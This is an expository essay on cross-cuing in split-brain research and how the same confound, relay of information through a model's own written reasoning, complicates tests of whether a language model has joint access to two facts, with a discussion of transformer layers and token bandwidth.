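# Cross-cuing through a system's own outputs as a confound in tests of joint access

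## What cross-cuing is and why it threatens a test of joint access

Cross-cuing (often spelled "cross-cueing") is the passing of information from one half of a divided brain to the other through an outward act. Researchers discovered it in split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two cerebral hemispheres, usually to treat epilepsy. One hemisphere can still inform the other through speech, a movement or a drawing, because the other hemisphere can hear, feel or see the result. A patient's correct answer to a question that needs two pieces of information therefore does not prove that something inside the patient's head had both, because the two pieces may have been combined only by way of the outside world. The same doubt applies to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

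The psychologist Michael Gazzaniga described the standard example in *The Split Brain in Man* (1967). He and his colleagues flashed a red or green light to only the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient and asked him to name the colour. The right hemisphere could not speak, so the answer came from the left hemisphere, which had no information about the colour, and at first the patient scored at about chance. After a few trials his score rose, but only when the examiner allowed a second guess. If the light was red and the patient guessed "red", he kept that answer, but if he guessed "green", he frowned, shook his head and corrected himself.

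Gazzaniga proposed that the right hemisphere, which had seen red, heard the wrong colour spoken and set off the frown and the head shake. The left hemisphere felt the head move and took this as a sign that the guess was wrong. Because there were only two colours, it could then name the other one. Someone who recorded only the final answers would have concluded that the patient had an internal path from right-hemisphere vision to speech, when the information had travelled through his frown and head shake.

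### How a stimulus reaches one hemisphere only

The experiment relies on a crossing in the visual system. Information from the left of the point a person is looking at goes to the right hemisphere, and information from the right goes to the left hemisphere (Gazzaniga, 1998). Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand, although both can move the upper arms. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. To show a picture to only one hemisphere, the experimenter asks the patient to keep looking at a central point and flashes the picture to the left or right of it, too briefly for the eyes to turn towards it.

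Bayne (2008), in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome*, describes a typical result. The experimenter flashes the word "key-ring" so that "key" falls in the left half of the visual field and "ring" in the right. The patient says that she saw "ring", but her left hand may pick out a picture of a key rather than one of a ring or a key-ring. Each part of the word has reached something in her that can act on it, but nothing she does suggests that the two parts have been combined. *Split-Brain*, a review by de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), reports that most patients also cannot say whether two shapes are the same when one falls on each side of the midline, though they can when both fall on the same side.

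The separation is not total, however. Some patients do compare shapes across the midline, and nearly all of those tested can integrate at least some kinds of stimuli across it, such as two tilted line segments that would or would not join up. De Haan and colleagues list three explanations for this remaining unity, which may all be partly right. Pathways below the cortex survive the surgery and may carry the information. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. The hemispheres may also cue each other, sometimes by eye or face movements too small for an observer to see. A correct combined answer does not by itself show which of these explanations apply, so the experimenter has to investigate further.

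### Joint access and what it is confused with

Joint access means that one process can use two contents in a single operation, such as comparing them or choosing an action that suits both. Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, define a similar notion called access unity. Two mental states with the contents P and Q are access-unified if the conjunction P∧Q is available for verbal report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. For example, someone who sees a book and feels a pain can report the two together, and can also look in the book for a remedy. The two states are access-unified even if she does neither.

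Bayne and Chalmers add that the contents must be accessible "in a certain direct sense". The word "direct" matters here because without it, a patient who could always bring two contents together by talking to himself would count as access-unified. Whether he should count is a hard question, and it is separate from whether he is in fact bringing the contents together that way.

Access to each of two contents separately can look like joint access. Bayne and Chalmers illustrate this with George Sperling's 1960 experiment on ordinary viewers. Sperling flashed three rows of four letters for a quarter of a second. A tone then indicated which row to report, and viewers got 3.3 of its four letters on average, whichever row it was. When Sperling asked for the whole display instead, they managed 4.5 of the twelve letters. Since the viewers did not know in advance which row they would have to report,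 about ten letters must have been available one row at a time, yet fewer than half of those were available together. Bayne and Chalmers explain this by a bottleneck that lets through either of two contents, P or Q, but not both at once. They allow other readings, for instance that the viewers had some inner access to the whole display but lost it while reporting.

Two correct reports given one after the other are weak evidence for a related reason: the first content may have gone out of use by the time the second comes in. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, put the point in logical form. Their subject is agents built from a language model plus software that gives it memory and tools. Write ◇p for "p holds at some step during the period under test". Then

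◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q,

but the converse fails. For a counterexample, let p hold only at step one and q only at step two. Each holds at some step, and at no step do both hold. An agent may thus state its role correctly when a tester asks for its role, and its privacy rule when a tester asks for the rule, and still never have had both in force at the moment it acted. The proof takes two lines, but it does mean that no number of separate correct answers can establish joint availability.

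Perrier and Bennett's own criterion would not rule out cross-cuing. They count an item as active when it is present in the agent's current state in a way that can affect the next step, and that state includes text the agent has just written. An agent that wrote down its role, then wrote down its rule, and then read both would meet the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), in its 2025 revision, comes closer to what a tester needs. Its example is a woman watching a protest from her car while a song plays on the radio. She has the combination in the same non-inferential way as she has either part, without first reporting what she sees, then reporting what she hears, and then inferring the combination. The entry calls this representational unity.

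Phenomenal unity, unlike access unity, concerns experience. Two experiences are phenomenally unified when there is something it is like to have both together. Bayne and Chalmers argue that a failure of access unity does not entail a failure of phenomenal unity. They describe a patient who sees a cat on the left and a dog on the right, says "dog", and slowly writes "CAT" with her left hand. They suggest that this behaviour is consistent with her having a single field of experience that contains both animals but being unable to use information about them together.

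Bayne later found problems with the comparison to Sperling that this suggestion relies on. Sperling's viewers said they had been aware of more than they could report, but split-brain patients do not say this. A bottleneck also doesn't explain why the patient can pick out a key with her left hand but not say "key", yet can say "ring" but not pick out a ring with that hand, since neither word seems harder to process. Bayne also found it plausible that anyone whose experiences of A and of B are phenomenally unified must have an experience of A-and-B. On that principle, the missing "key-ring" would be evidence of disunity. Yet he ultimately defended a model in which the patients' consciousness is always unified. De Haan and colleagues, a group that includes Bayne and several others on different sides of the dispute, conclude that the existing evidence cannot show whether a split brain holds one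 conscious agent or two. Researchers can test for joint access while that dispute remains open, though the result will not settle it.

### Why testers ask conjunctive questions

Separate questions cannot reveal joint access, so an experimenter asks a conjunctive question, whose correct answer depends on two contents together. One of the simplest is "Are the two shapes the same?" If matches and mismatches are equally common, a process with access to only one of the shapes can do no better than guess.

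A good conjunctive question tests only for the combination. "Key-ring" is slightly flawed in this respect, as Bayne points out, because seeing a stimulus as the word "key-ring" requires more than seeing that it contains the words "key" and "ring". A person might have both words jointly available and still fail to form the compound. A wrong answer to such a question therefore has more than one possible explanation, though Bayne does not think this one explains the patient's failure in the experiment, where the patient shows no sign of having the two words together in any form.

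Even if a question needs both contents and the answers are right far more often than chance, cross-cuing means we can't conclude that some process had both. Gazzaniga's colour experiment had only one content to transfer, but a version could have two. Suppose the left hemisphere sees a green light, the right hemisphere sees a red one, and the experimenter asks whether the colours match. The patient says, "They match, both green." The right hemisphere hears this and sets off a frown, and the patient says, "No, they're different." The answer is correct and depends on both colours, but no connection inside the brain has brought the two together.

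Cross-cuing could also occur through writing in the case of the cat and the dog. Bayne and Chalmers mention that if the patient writes with her left hand in the right half of her visual field, she may see what the hand has written, and that in some cases her right hand then scratches it out. If she left the word in place, her left hemisphere could read "CAT", add it to the dog it had already seen, and name both animals. This is an example of relay through outputs, in which one content reaches the process that answers only because the system first expressed it and then read its own expression.

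### The same doubt about a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the model makes a forward pass, a single run through all its layers, which takes in the text so far and gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, so whatever the model writes becomes part of the input for what it writes next. Many models now work through a problem at length in writing before they answer. This text, which the user may or may not see, is called written reasoning or chain of thought.

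According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, carries richer information from one forward pass to the next than the transcript could. But of everything that carries over, the text is the part the model has expressed, so it corresponds to the patient's frown or to the word "CAT" on the paper.

In an invented case, a model has learned in training that the painter Ilse Brandt was born in 1871 and the composer Tomas Reyk in 1868. When a tester asks for either year alone, the model gives it correctly. The tester then asks which of the two was born first, and the model writes out some reasoning before answering "Reyk".

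One possible explanation for this answer is that the model internally retrieved both years from what it had learned and compared them, and that comparison produced the answer "Reyk". On this explanation, any sentences the model wrote beforehand had no effect on the answer.

The rival explanation is that the model passed the two years to itself through its own output. It recovered only Brandt's year to write "Brandt was born in 1871", and then only Reyk's to write "Reyk was born in 1868". The forward pass that produced the answer found both years in the text and compared them, much as it would have if the tester had typed them in. On this account, no process in the model could use the two years together until both were in the text.

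Even in the relay story, the last forward pass uses both years in one operation, just as the left hemisphere that reads "CAT" ends up with both animals. The stories differ in how the contents became available, which is what the tester wanted to find out. If the relay story is true, the tester has learned that the model can state each of two facts and compare two numbers in its context, which is useful to know but is a different result.

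The parallel with split-brain patients is imperfect. Experimenters have reason to suspect cuing in a patient because a surgeon has cut the main connection between the hemispheres. The model has no such cut, and the same network performs every forward pass. Cuing is still a concern because the model's outputs return to it as inputs at every step, so it can always relay information through them, whether or not it needs to.

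A tester cannot tell which story is true by reading the written reasoning. Other papers have compared chain of thought with split-brain patients, but they draw on a different finding: the speaking left hemisphere will make up an explanation for something the right hemisphere did, without access to the real cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) offers this as a speculative analogy for models whose written steps mask the parallel computation underneath, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) draws a similar comparison. In cases like these the words come afterward and don't affect the result, whereas in cross-cuing the result depends on the words, or the frown. The two sentences about Brandt and Reyk would look the same either way, so a tester has to prevent the model from writing the years down, or change one of them, and see what happens to the answer.

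## How cross-cuing was detected in split-brain patients

Researchers had to block the cue or find some trace of it to detect cross-cuing in patients. They held the head or eyes still, measured how long answers took, and chose material that would be hard to convey through a cue. Each method exposed cases of cross-cuing, but none has settled every case.

### Holding the head and eyes still

The first restraint experiments used monkeys. After split-brain surgery, monkeys could still reach accurately with either hand when only one hemisphere could see the target. This was surprising for the hand on the same side as the seeing hemisphere, because the other hemisphere mainly controls that hand. Gazzaniga had found that the seeing hemisphere could still guide the hand after severe damage to its frontal and parietal lobes, which counted against direct control from that side. It could also do so after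 a deeper cut, down to the base of the brain, which counted against a path below the corpus callosum. He suggested that the seeing hemisphere turned the animal's eyes and head towards the target, and that the other hemisphere could feel where they were pointing and send the hand there.

Gazzaniga (1969), in *Cross-Cuing Mechanisms and Ipsilateral Eye-Hand Control in Split-Brain Monkeys*, tested this idea by preventing monkeys from turning their heads. In four monkeys, surgery had divided the connections between the hemispheres and the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross. Each eye then sent information only to the hemisphere on its own side, so he could choose which hemisphere saw by letting the animal use only one eye. In three control animals, visual information could still reach both hemispheres.

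Each monkey faced a row of ten levers. One lit up at random, and the monkey got grape juice for pressing it. Bolts in the skull held a light aluminium cap, which Gazzaniga attached to a ball-and-socket camera mount. The monkey could turn its head freely when the joint was loose, but could move only its eyes when it was tight.

The control animals did well whether their heads were free or clamped, so the clamp alone did not make the task hard. The split-brain monkeys had most trouble when the seeing eye and the hand were on the same side. They were fairly accurate with their heads free for lights in the part of the field that the eye could still see, but they did much worse with their heads held. Gazzaniga usually ran the head-free trials first, so practice should have helped on the head-held trials, which makes the drop more convincing. But he did not print the scores, so readers cannot judge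 how large the drop was.

The monkeys also improved with practice while their heads were still held. Gazzaniga thought they had come to rely on the only cue left, the position of their eyes. If he was right, holding their heads had not stopped the cuing. Someone who first tested the animals after long practice might have concluded that they used no cue.

Keeping a monkey's eyes still would have been difficult, but people can do this when asked. Gazzaniga (1969), in *Eye Position and Visual Motor Coordination*, tested one person with an intact brain and two split-brain patients, L.B. and N.G. Each sat in a dark room, with a holder and bite board to steady the head, and looked at a central light while electrodes recorded eye movements. One of ten buttons to the left of centre then lit up for a tenth of a second, so that only the right hemisphere saw it. The person had to touch that button with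 the right hand, which the left hemisphere mainly controls. In one condition, they could look towards the button after it went dark, while in the other they had to keep their eyes on the central light until the hand had finished moving.

The person with an intact brain managed both conditions. The patients' right-hand pointing was accurate when they could move their eyes, but awkward and inaccurate when they kept their eyes still. Their left hands were accurate in both conditions, so the right hemisphere must have known where the light had been. The left hemisphere had apparently been getting the position from the eyes. Gazzaniga added that the right hemisphere's movement plan could not have crossed inside the brain, because the right hand would then have been accurate even with the eyes still. The study had only two patients and usually about twenty trials or more per condition, but the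 left-hand comparison makes its result hard to explain in any other way.

Sometimes an examiner noticed a cue during a test and asked the patient to stop. Downey (2017) argues in *Split-brain syndrome and extended perceptual consciousness* that well-practised cues can help unify a patient's perception, and quotes several examples from the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen. In one, the patient N.G. at first pointed to her choices immediately with her hand. Partway through the test, she began to pause and move her head until her chin pointed at one of the choices, and then pointed to the same one with her hand. When the examiner asked her not to move her head, she went back to pointing without the pause. The anecdote would be stronger evidence if it included her accuracy before and after the request, because a head movement can accompany an answer without helping to produce it.

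Other patients used sound or touch. Four months after his operation, a patient called R.M. named an ashtray in his left hand only after he struck the table with it and heard the noise. He could not name a pair of glasses until he tried to put them on. These cues often failed, and he still called a watch a pencil when he held it to his left ear. According to Bogen, the patients rarely if ever met one another, so they seem to have found such tricks independently. An examiner who hears an ashtray hit the table can discount the answer that follows, but some cues may be too small for anyone to notice.

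### Measuring how long the answer takes

A cue takes time to make and to perceive, so a delay can reveal it even when nobody sees anything move. Gazzaniga and the neuroscientist Steven Hillyard relied on this in 1971. *Unifying control over the body*, a 2018 letter by Volz, Hillyard, Gazzaniga and colleagues, describes what they found. L.B. and another patient, C.C., could say which of two numbers had appeared in the left visual field, although only the right hemisphere had seen it. But they answered 200 to 300 milliseconds later than when the number appeared on the right, where the speaking hemisphere could see it directly.

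L.B. could name the digits from 2 to 9 when they appeared one at a time on the left. The time he took increased linearly with the size of the digit. He admitted that he had been counting silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

Response times would rise in a straight line if the left hemisphere was counting upwards and the right hemisphere reacted in some way when the count reached the digit it had seen, because each extra number would add about the same amount of time. The reaction could be as simple as the frown in Gazzaniga's colour experiment, since its timing would identify the digit. If the digit's identity had passed directly to the left hemisphere, there is no obvious reason why an 8 should take longer than a 3.

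The straight line is better evidence of a strategy than the delay, because a fixed delay could come from a slow path inside the brain as well as from a cue. The times support L.B.'s account that he was going through the digits one by one, but they do not show how the signal to stop counting reached the left hemisphere. Volz and colleagues say it was unclear whether the signal involved tiny muscle movements or stayed inside the brain, on a path below the cortex.

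Johnson (1980) used a wider set of tests and found that all the split-brain patients named stimuli on the left more slowly than stimuli on the right, except for faces. People with intact brains were equally fast on both sides. The patients who were best at naming were generally worst at judging whether stimuli on the two sides were the same. This is odd if naming works by giving the left hemisphere a usable copy of what the right hemisphere saw, since the left hemisphere should then be able to compare the copy with what it saw itself. Possibly, some patients' right hemispheres can say a few words, which would let those patients name the stimulus without any transfer.

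### Choosing material that a cue cannot carry

Researchers can also use a task that requires more detailed information than a cue can convey. In his monkey paper, Gazzaniga mentions a test in which human patients had to move individual fingers. A turn of the head can show the other hemisphere where to move an arm, but not which finger to bend. The patients remained unable to control individual fingers from the hemisphere on the same side as the hand.

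The best-known example of this approach is a drawing test that Alan Kingstone and Gazzaniga gave to a patient called J.W. They flashed one word to each hemisphere and asked him to draw what he had seen. When the words were "bow" and "arrow", he drew a bow and arrow. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Gazzaniga recalls that they first thought one hemisphere had combined the two words and then directed the drawing. They changed their minds after trying pairs of words that mean something different when combined. For "sky" and "scraper", J.W. drew a sky above a comb-like scraper rather than a tall building.

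The researchers concluded that one hemisphere drew its word and the other then took control of the same hand and added its own. The bow and arrow had looked like a single idea only because the two things usually go together. The researchers also checked that a hemisphere could combine two words when it received both. They flashed "fire" and then "arm" to the right hemisphere, and the left hand drew a rifle rather than an arm on fire. Without this control, the literal drawings might only have meant that the patient was bad at compound words.

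Kingstone and Gazzaniga's 1995 report also included the pair "hot" and "dog", and later accounts disagree about what J.W. drew. Volz and colleagues (2018) say that his left hand drew a fire for "hot", the right hemisphere's word, and then added a dog on top of it. Kingstone and Michael Miller, in a 2005 paper, describe a drawing of a dog panting in the heat, as does Downey. Miller also co-wrote the 2018 letter with Volz, so he is an author of both versions. They all agree that J.W. never drew a frankfurter in a bun.

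Drawing a dog on top of a fire doesn't require any process to have both words, since each hemisphere need only draw its own. A panting dog is harder to draw this way, because whatever drew the tongue seems to have taken the heat into account. Cross-cuing could still explain this. If one hemisphere had already drawn something hot, the other would have seen it on the paper when it came to draw the dog.

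The pair "ten" and "o'clock" raises a similar possibility. The left hemisphere saw "o'clock" and the right saw "ten", and J.W. drew a clock showing ten o'clock. On Kingstone and Gazzaniga's account, as Downey reports it, the left hemisphere used the left hand to draw the clock, and the right hemisphere then took over the hand and drew the clock's hands. To place them correctly, the right hemisphere had to use both the word it had seen and the clock in front of it. If so, the drawing relayed information from the left hemisphere to the right, whereas the bow and arrow could have been two separate drawings on one sheet. Kingstone and Gazzaniga's comment that the integration took place "on the sheet of paper in the drawing itself" covers both cases.

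This explanation requires that both hemispheres can control the same hand, which Miller and Kingstone tested directly in 2005. They found that each hemisphere could draw words with either hand, and concluded that switching control of a hand between hemispheres can create the illusion that ideas have passed between them below the cortex.

J.W. could also relay information through speech. About thirteen years after his operation, he began to speak from his right hemisphere as well as his left, according to Scientific American. In a 1996 study, Gazzaniga and colleagues found that J.W.'s left hemisphere built on words that his right hemisphere had spoken.

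Demanding material has its own limitation, because an internal path, like a cue, might be too crude to carry it. Myers (1984) found that patients could sometimes name simple stimuli in the left visual field or combine them with stimuli on the right, but could not name more complex pictures and words. They could still say something relevant about these, such as the category or the context. Myers attributed some of this to channels in the brainstem. If such channels carry only part of the content, a patient who succeeds with simple material and fails with complex material may be using either a cue or an internal path.

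### Patients who can locate a stimulus but cannot compare two

This problem is at the centre of a dispute that began in 2017, when Yair Pinto and colleagues published a study of two split-brain patients. They used an eye-tracker to check that each stimulus fell in only one half of the visual field, and they compared answers given with the left hand, the right hand and the voice. Summarising the results in *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) write that the half of the field in which a stimulus appeared made a large difference in most tasks, but accuracy was similar for all three kinds of answer and well above chance. The patients could detect and locate stimuli anywhere in the field with either hand or by speaking, but they could not say whether two stimuli were the same when one appeared on each side.

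Pinto and colleagues took this to mean that the patients' perception was divided but each patient was still a single conscious agent. Volz and Gazzaniga objected that cross-cuing could explain the results without a single agent. Pinto and colleagues replied that the patients were not significantly slower to locate a stimulus with the hand controlled by the hemisphere that had not seen it. A cue would therefore have had to work almost as fast as processing within one hemisphere.

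They also argued that patients have little reason to develop elaborate cues, because in daily life both hemispheres see everything as soon as the eyes and head move. They added that a cue probably cannot carry more than about one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question, while most of their tasks required more. This second argument is weaker than it sounds, because L.B. could name eight different digits with what seems to have been one simple signal, given at the right moment in the count.

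In response to the timing argument, Volz and colleagues pointed out that the patients had undergone surgery many years before the tests. In their view, patients would have had to learn fast ways of sharing location between the hemispheres to walk or drive safely, for example when an obstacle suddenly appears on one side. They suggested that tiny eye or face movements could easily signal where something is but would have trouble signalling what it is. They said Pinto's data fit this pattern, since a patient could report the location of a stimulus but not its identity when the other hemisphere had seen it.

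The claim that only location crossed over does not seem to hold for the whole study. Pinto and colleagues include labelling among the tasks in which accuracy was well above chance for every kind of answer. Volz and colleagues themselves say elsewhere in their letter that the patients gave accurate spoken answers about left-field stimuli in several of the experiments.

The letter also raises the two cue-free explanations that de Haan and colleagues list. First, a path below the cortex, in this case through the midbrain, might carry rough information about location. Second, each hemisphere might control the hand on its own side, which would explain why there was no delay. Volz and colleagues acknowledge that this second explanation cannot account for the spoken answers, and Pinto and colleagues reply that there is very little evidence that such control is precise enough for pointing.

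Gazzaniga's own experiment with L.B. and N.G. is a problem for both explanations. Neither patient could point accurately with the right hand to a light on the left while keeping the eyes still, and in 1969 he concluded that the main mechanism was neither same-side control nor a path below the corpus callosum. Lausberg (2003) likewise writes that, in patients with a complete cut, a hemisphere cannot precisely locate a stimulus from visual information on its own side. Other findings fit the letter better. J.W.'s hemispheres could each draw with either hand, and in the 1980s the psychologist Jeffrey Holtzman found that each hemisphere could direct attention to certain points in the other's half of the visual field. Patients may differ, either because of their surgery or because some have had longer to practise.

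Pinto and colleagues (2017) did not report reaction times for the spoken answers. Same-side control of the hand could not explain those answers, so a reliable delay would have been evidence of a cue or some other indirect transfer. For the hand responses, the lack of a significant difference in reaction times is hard to interpret. With only two patients, the study could have missed a real difference, and even equal times would be compatible with same-side control.

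Volz and colleagues also cite experiments in which split-brain patients did better than people with intact brains, which cross-cuing is unlikely to explain. In a 1985 experiment, patients remembered two visual sequences, one in each half of the visual field, and could match either to a later one, while people with intact brains could not remember both. In a 1994 experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the search display extended across both halves of the field, but people with intact brains showed no such benefit. Pinto and colleagues object that other studies have found an advantage for divided displays in people with intact brains. Volz and colleagues answer that these two experiments tested such people and found no advantage. The results are good evidence that the hemispheres can process separate material in parallel, but they do not explain how Pinto's patients could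 report a stimulus that the responding hemisphere had not seen.

### The later experiments with D.D.C.

In 2023, Pinto and a larger group retested D.D.C., one of the patients from the earlier study. Surgeons had removed his whole corpus callosum and most of the anterior commissure, a smaller bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres. In the first experiment, two shapes appeared together for 0.12 seconds, and he said whether they were the same. He did better than chance when both were in one half of his visual field, but not when there was one on each side. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the trials with one shape on each side, compared with 21% of the trials with both on one side. He also said the task was much easier when the shapes were on opposite sides of the centre. His impression of having seen both shapes together therefore did not indicate whether he could compare them.

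In the second experiment, D.D.C. saw the two stimuli one after the other. The first was a square or a circle, shown on the left or right. After a pause, a question mark or an X appeared, again on the left or right. If it was an X, he had to choose "X" from a screen showing the three options. If it was a question mark, he had to choose the shape he had seen earlier. He answered aloud.

D.D.C. was right on 80.8% of trials when the two stimuli had appeared on different sides, and on 74.2% when they had appeared on the same side. He could ignore the first shape when he saw an X, so Pinto and colleagues also analysed the question-mark trials alone, where he was right on 68.7% and 58.7% respectively. They report that all four figures were well above chance and that the difference between sides was not significant. When they asked him to compare the same stimuli directly across the midline, he was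 still at chance.

Pinto and colleagues explain this with two routes. In an intact brain, a fast, automatic route through the corpus callosum combines the two halves of the visual field, but D.D.C. has lost this route. They propose that a slower, deliberate route remains, which might carry the idea of a square, or even the word "square", rather than the shape's visual details. They think this slower route may run below the cortex, but accept that they cannot rule out complex cross-cuing.

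They consider cross-cuing unlikely because the responding hemisphere would have to question the other on half the trials, and the patient would notice. In their experience, no patient has mentioned doing this. L.B. did mention his counting, so patients can notice a cuing strategy. But if cues become automatic with practice, as Volz and colleagues believe, a patient's silence is not strong evidence that there were none.

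Pinto and colleagues also consider whether the pause gave D.D.C. more time for a cue. They answer that an earlier patient with a partly cut corpus callosum failed a matching task that included a delay. This counts against the idea that a delay alone is enough, but the earlier patient did a different task, and D.D.C. might have had a cue that the other patient lacked or could not use.

He might have used a fairly simple cue. The three options stayed on the screen until he answered, and the published rule for discarding trials with eye movements seems to apply only up to the end of each flash. If a square had appeared on the left and the question mark on the right, the right hemisphere could have turned his eyes to the square on the response screen, and the left hemisphere could then have named whatever he was looking at. L.B. and N.G. had used much the same cue when they pointed at buttons.

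Such a glance would also explain why D.D.C. failed the first experiment. When two shapes appear together on opposite sides, neither hemisphere can tell whether they match, so neither can tell which answer to look at. The results don't show that he used a glance, but because he may have, the contrast between the two experiments is weaker evidence for a deliberate internal route than it first appears.

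The second experiment was also undemanding, because the other hemisphere had to indicate at most which of two shapes had appeared on each trial, either square or circle, or question mark or X. The question mark and the X were different colours, and the question mark was nearly five times as bright, so a signal too crude to convey shape could have distinguished them. Pinto and colleagues describe D.D.C.'s memory for the first shape as almost perfect, but he was wrong on nearly a third of the question-mark trials with stimuli on different sides.

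### What each method can rule out

The methods differ in which explanations they can separate. The table shows the result each method should give under each explanation.

| Explanation for the combined answer | Hold the head and eyes still | Time the answer | Use demanding material |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outward cue | Accuracy falls, unless another cue is available | Slower, unless the cue is well practised | Simple content succeeds and detailed content fails |
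| A path below the cortex | Little change | Possibly slower | Simple content succeeds and detailed content fails |
| Same-side control of the hand | Little change | Little or no delay | Pointing or drawing succeeds, but speech and single-finger movements fail |
| Two separate outputs that look combined | Little change | No clear prediction | Ordinary pairs look combined, but compounds come out literally |

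The last column is the same for an outward cue and a path below the cortex, so testing with harder material cannot distinguish them. Restraining the patient's movements can, but only for movements the experimenter thought to prevent. If accuracy falls, and control subjects and the other hand are unaffected, this is good evidence that the movement was carrying information. If accuracy does not fall, the patient may have an internal path or may be using a different movement. This result calls for caution because the head-held monkeys got better at the task without any change to their brains' connections.

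A pattern in the answer times can reveal more than a single delay, as it did with L.B., but only if the experimenter varies something that should affect how long the suspected strategy takes. L.B.'s counting would have been much harder to recognise if the experiment had used only the digits 2 and 3.

Volz and colleagues recommend recording eye movements and muscle activity throughout a test, and recording brain activity to find out what each hemisphere is doing. Researchers would then not have to guess in advance which movement to prevent, although muscle recordings can only detect cues in the muscles being recorded. It would also be useful to test D.D.C. without the response screen and require him to keep his eyes on the centre until he had answered. If his accuracy then fell to chance, he had probably been using his eyes as a cue. If it stayed the same, a glance could not explain it, but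 a smaller movement or a path below the cortex still could.

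## The routes by which two contents can meet in a language model

Researchers who test split-brain patients have to guess which paths the surgery left intact. In a language model, however, engineers specify every connection, so anyone who knows the design can list the ways one part of the computation can affect another. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. In a standard transformer, two contents can meet either inside the network or through text the model has written.

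### Up the layers and across the text

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called the token's state, which each layer then revises. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) defines a layer as first using attention to gather information from other tokens' states, with more weight on those that seem relevant, and then combining the result with the token's own state. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's state to choose the next token.

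Attention cannot look everywhere. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, describe the mask that stops a token from attending to anything after it. Each layer also reads only the states that the layer below has produced. If h(i, ℓ) is the state of token i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) depends only on h(1, ℓ − 1), h(2, ℓ − 1), …, h(i, ℓ − 1).

Each step of a path through the network goes up one layer and either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. If the model computes something at token 5 in layer 20, the result can affect token 9 from layer 21 upwards. It cannot reach layer 3 at any token by such a path, however long the text becomes.

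Adding a token doesn't change the states of earlier tokens, because they can't attend to it. The software therefore keeps what attention needs from them in the key-value cache. The keys help determine how relevant each earlier token is, and the values hold the information that attention passes on. *Stochastic KV Routing* (Filippova, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) explains that the cache exists to avoid repeating computation. A new token reads the same things from the cache that it would read if the model reprocessed the whole text, so the cache doesn't open a new path.

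When a tester asks whether Brandt or Reyk was born first, the model may have retrieved 1871 at the end of Brandt's name and 1868 at the end of Reyk's by the middle layers. In a higher layer, it can then attend to both years from the last token of the question and compare them. This would be joint access without any relay through outputs, and it requires only that the model retrieve both years early enough to leave some layers for the comparison.

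### The token as the way back down

A result from the top layers can get back to the bottom layers only through the chosen token, which the model takes in at the first layer. This channel is narrow because, as *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (2026) notes, the model discards the top layer's state. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) likewise treats chain of thought as the only route from later layers to earlier ones in a transformer.

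A choice among V tokens can carry at most log₂ V bits, which is about 16.6 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A token carries that much only if all the tokens were equally likely, and in ordinary prose the next word is often easy to predict. The software also usually picks the token with some randomness, so part of the information it carries to the next pass comes from chance rather than from the state that produced it.

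A model's internal states are far larger than the tokens it outputs. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, 28 layers and states of 2,048 numbers. A token from this vocabulary carries at most 17.2 bits. If each number takes up 16 bits, the state behind that token takes up 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much. A cache with a full-sized key and value for every layer would hold about 1.8 million bits per token. These are storage sizes, and a model is unlikely to put separate information in every bit. Choosing a token still loses some information, because, as *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) notes, the final state holds richer information about the possible next tokens than the chosen token does.

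Even so, the channel can carry enough information for cross-cuing. Identifying one year in a span of 200 takes about 7.6 bits, so a single token could carry a birth year. Two years would take 15.3 bits, and one token could carry both if the model had a code for combining them. Pinto and colleagues argued that a patient's cue probably carries no more than about one bit. A tester cannot use that argument against relay in a model, because ten tokens of written reasoning could carry up to 166 bits.

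Written tokens also give the model more positions at which to compute. Each token has a state at every layer, and later tokens can read those states from the cache. The model could write "Let me think about this" and retrieve both years while processing those words, although they mention neither. This computation still only moves up through the layers, so the extra positions don't increase its depth. If a model answers better after written reasoning, the message in the text, the extra positions, or both may have helped. Filler tokens offer a way to separate these effects because they add positions without the message.

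### How much computation fits between two written tokens

Each step goes up a layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take in one forward pass. Today's frontier models probably have around 100 layers, according to *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 Astral Codex Ten commentary.

Suppose a model has L layers. It needs a of them to reach a first result, and b more for an operation that depends on that result. It can do both in one pass only if

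a + b ≤ L.

A model with 28 layers cannot compute a first result that takes 20 layers and then perform a second operation that takes 12 in the same forward pass. If it writes the first result down, the next pass has all 28 layers available, which is more than enough for the second operation.

The model can retrieve the two birth years in parallel because neither retrieval depends on the other, so it needs only enough layers for the slower one plus the comparison. In a two-hop question, the second retrieval can't begin until the first has found the bridge entity, so the model needs enough layers to do both in sequence. This count is a simplification, because layers are not interchangeable and a given layer may not be able to do the operation needed next.

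Feng and colleagues proved a more general version of the depth argument for two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. If the number of layers is fixed and the width of the states grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem size, each task has a size at which no such transformer can answer every case correctly without writing out steps. This is because the work can't be divided into enough parallel parts, not because there is too much of it. If the transformer can write out its steps, five layers of fixed width are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations. Each output goes back in as input, so the "effective depth" grows with the number of steps written.

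The impossibility result assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates can take majority votes. NC¹ circuits have simpler gates, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most complexity theorists believe that the classes differ, though nobody has proved it.

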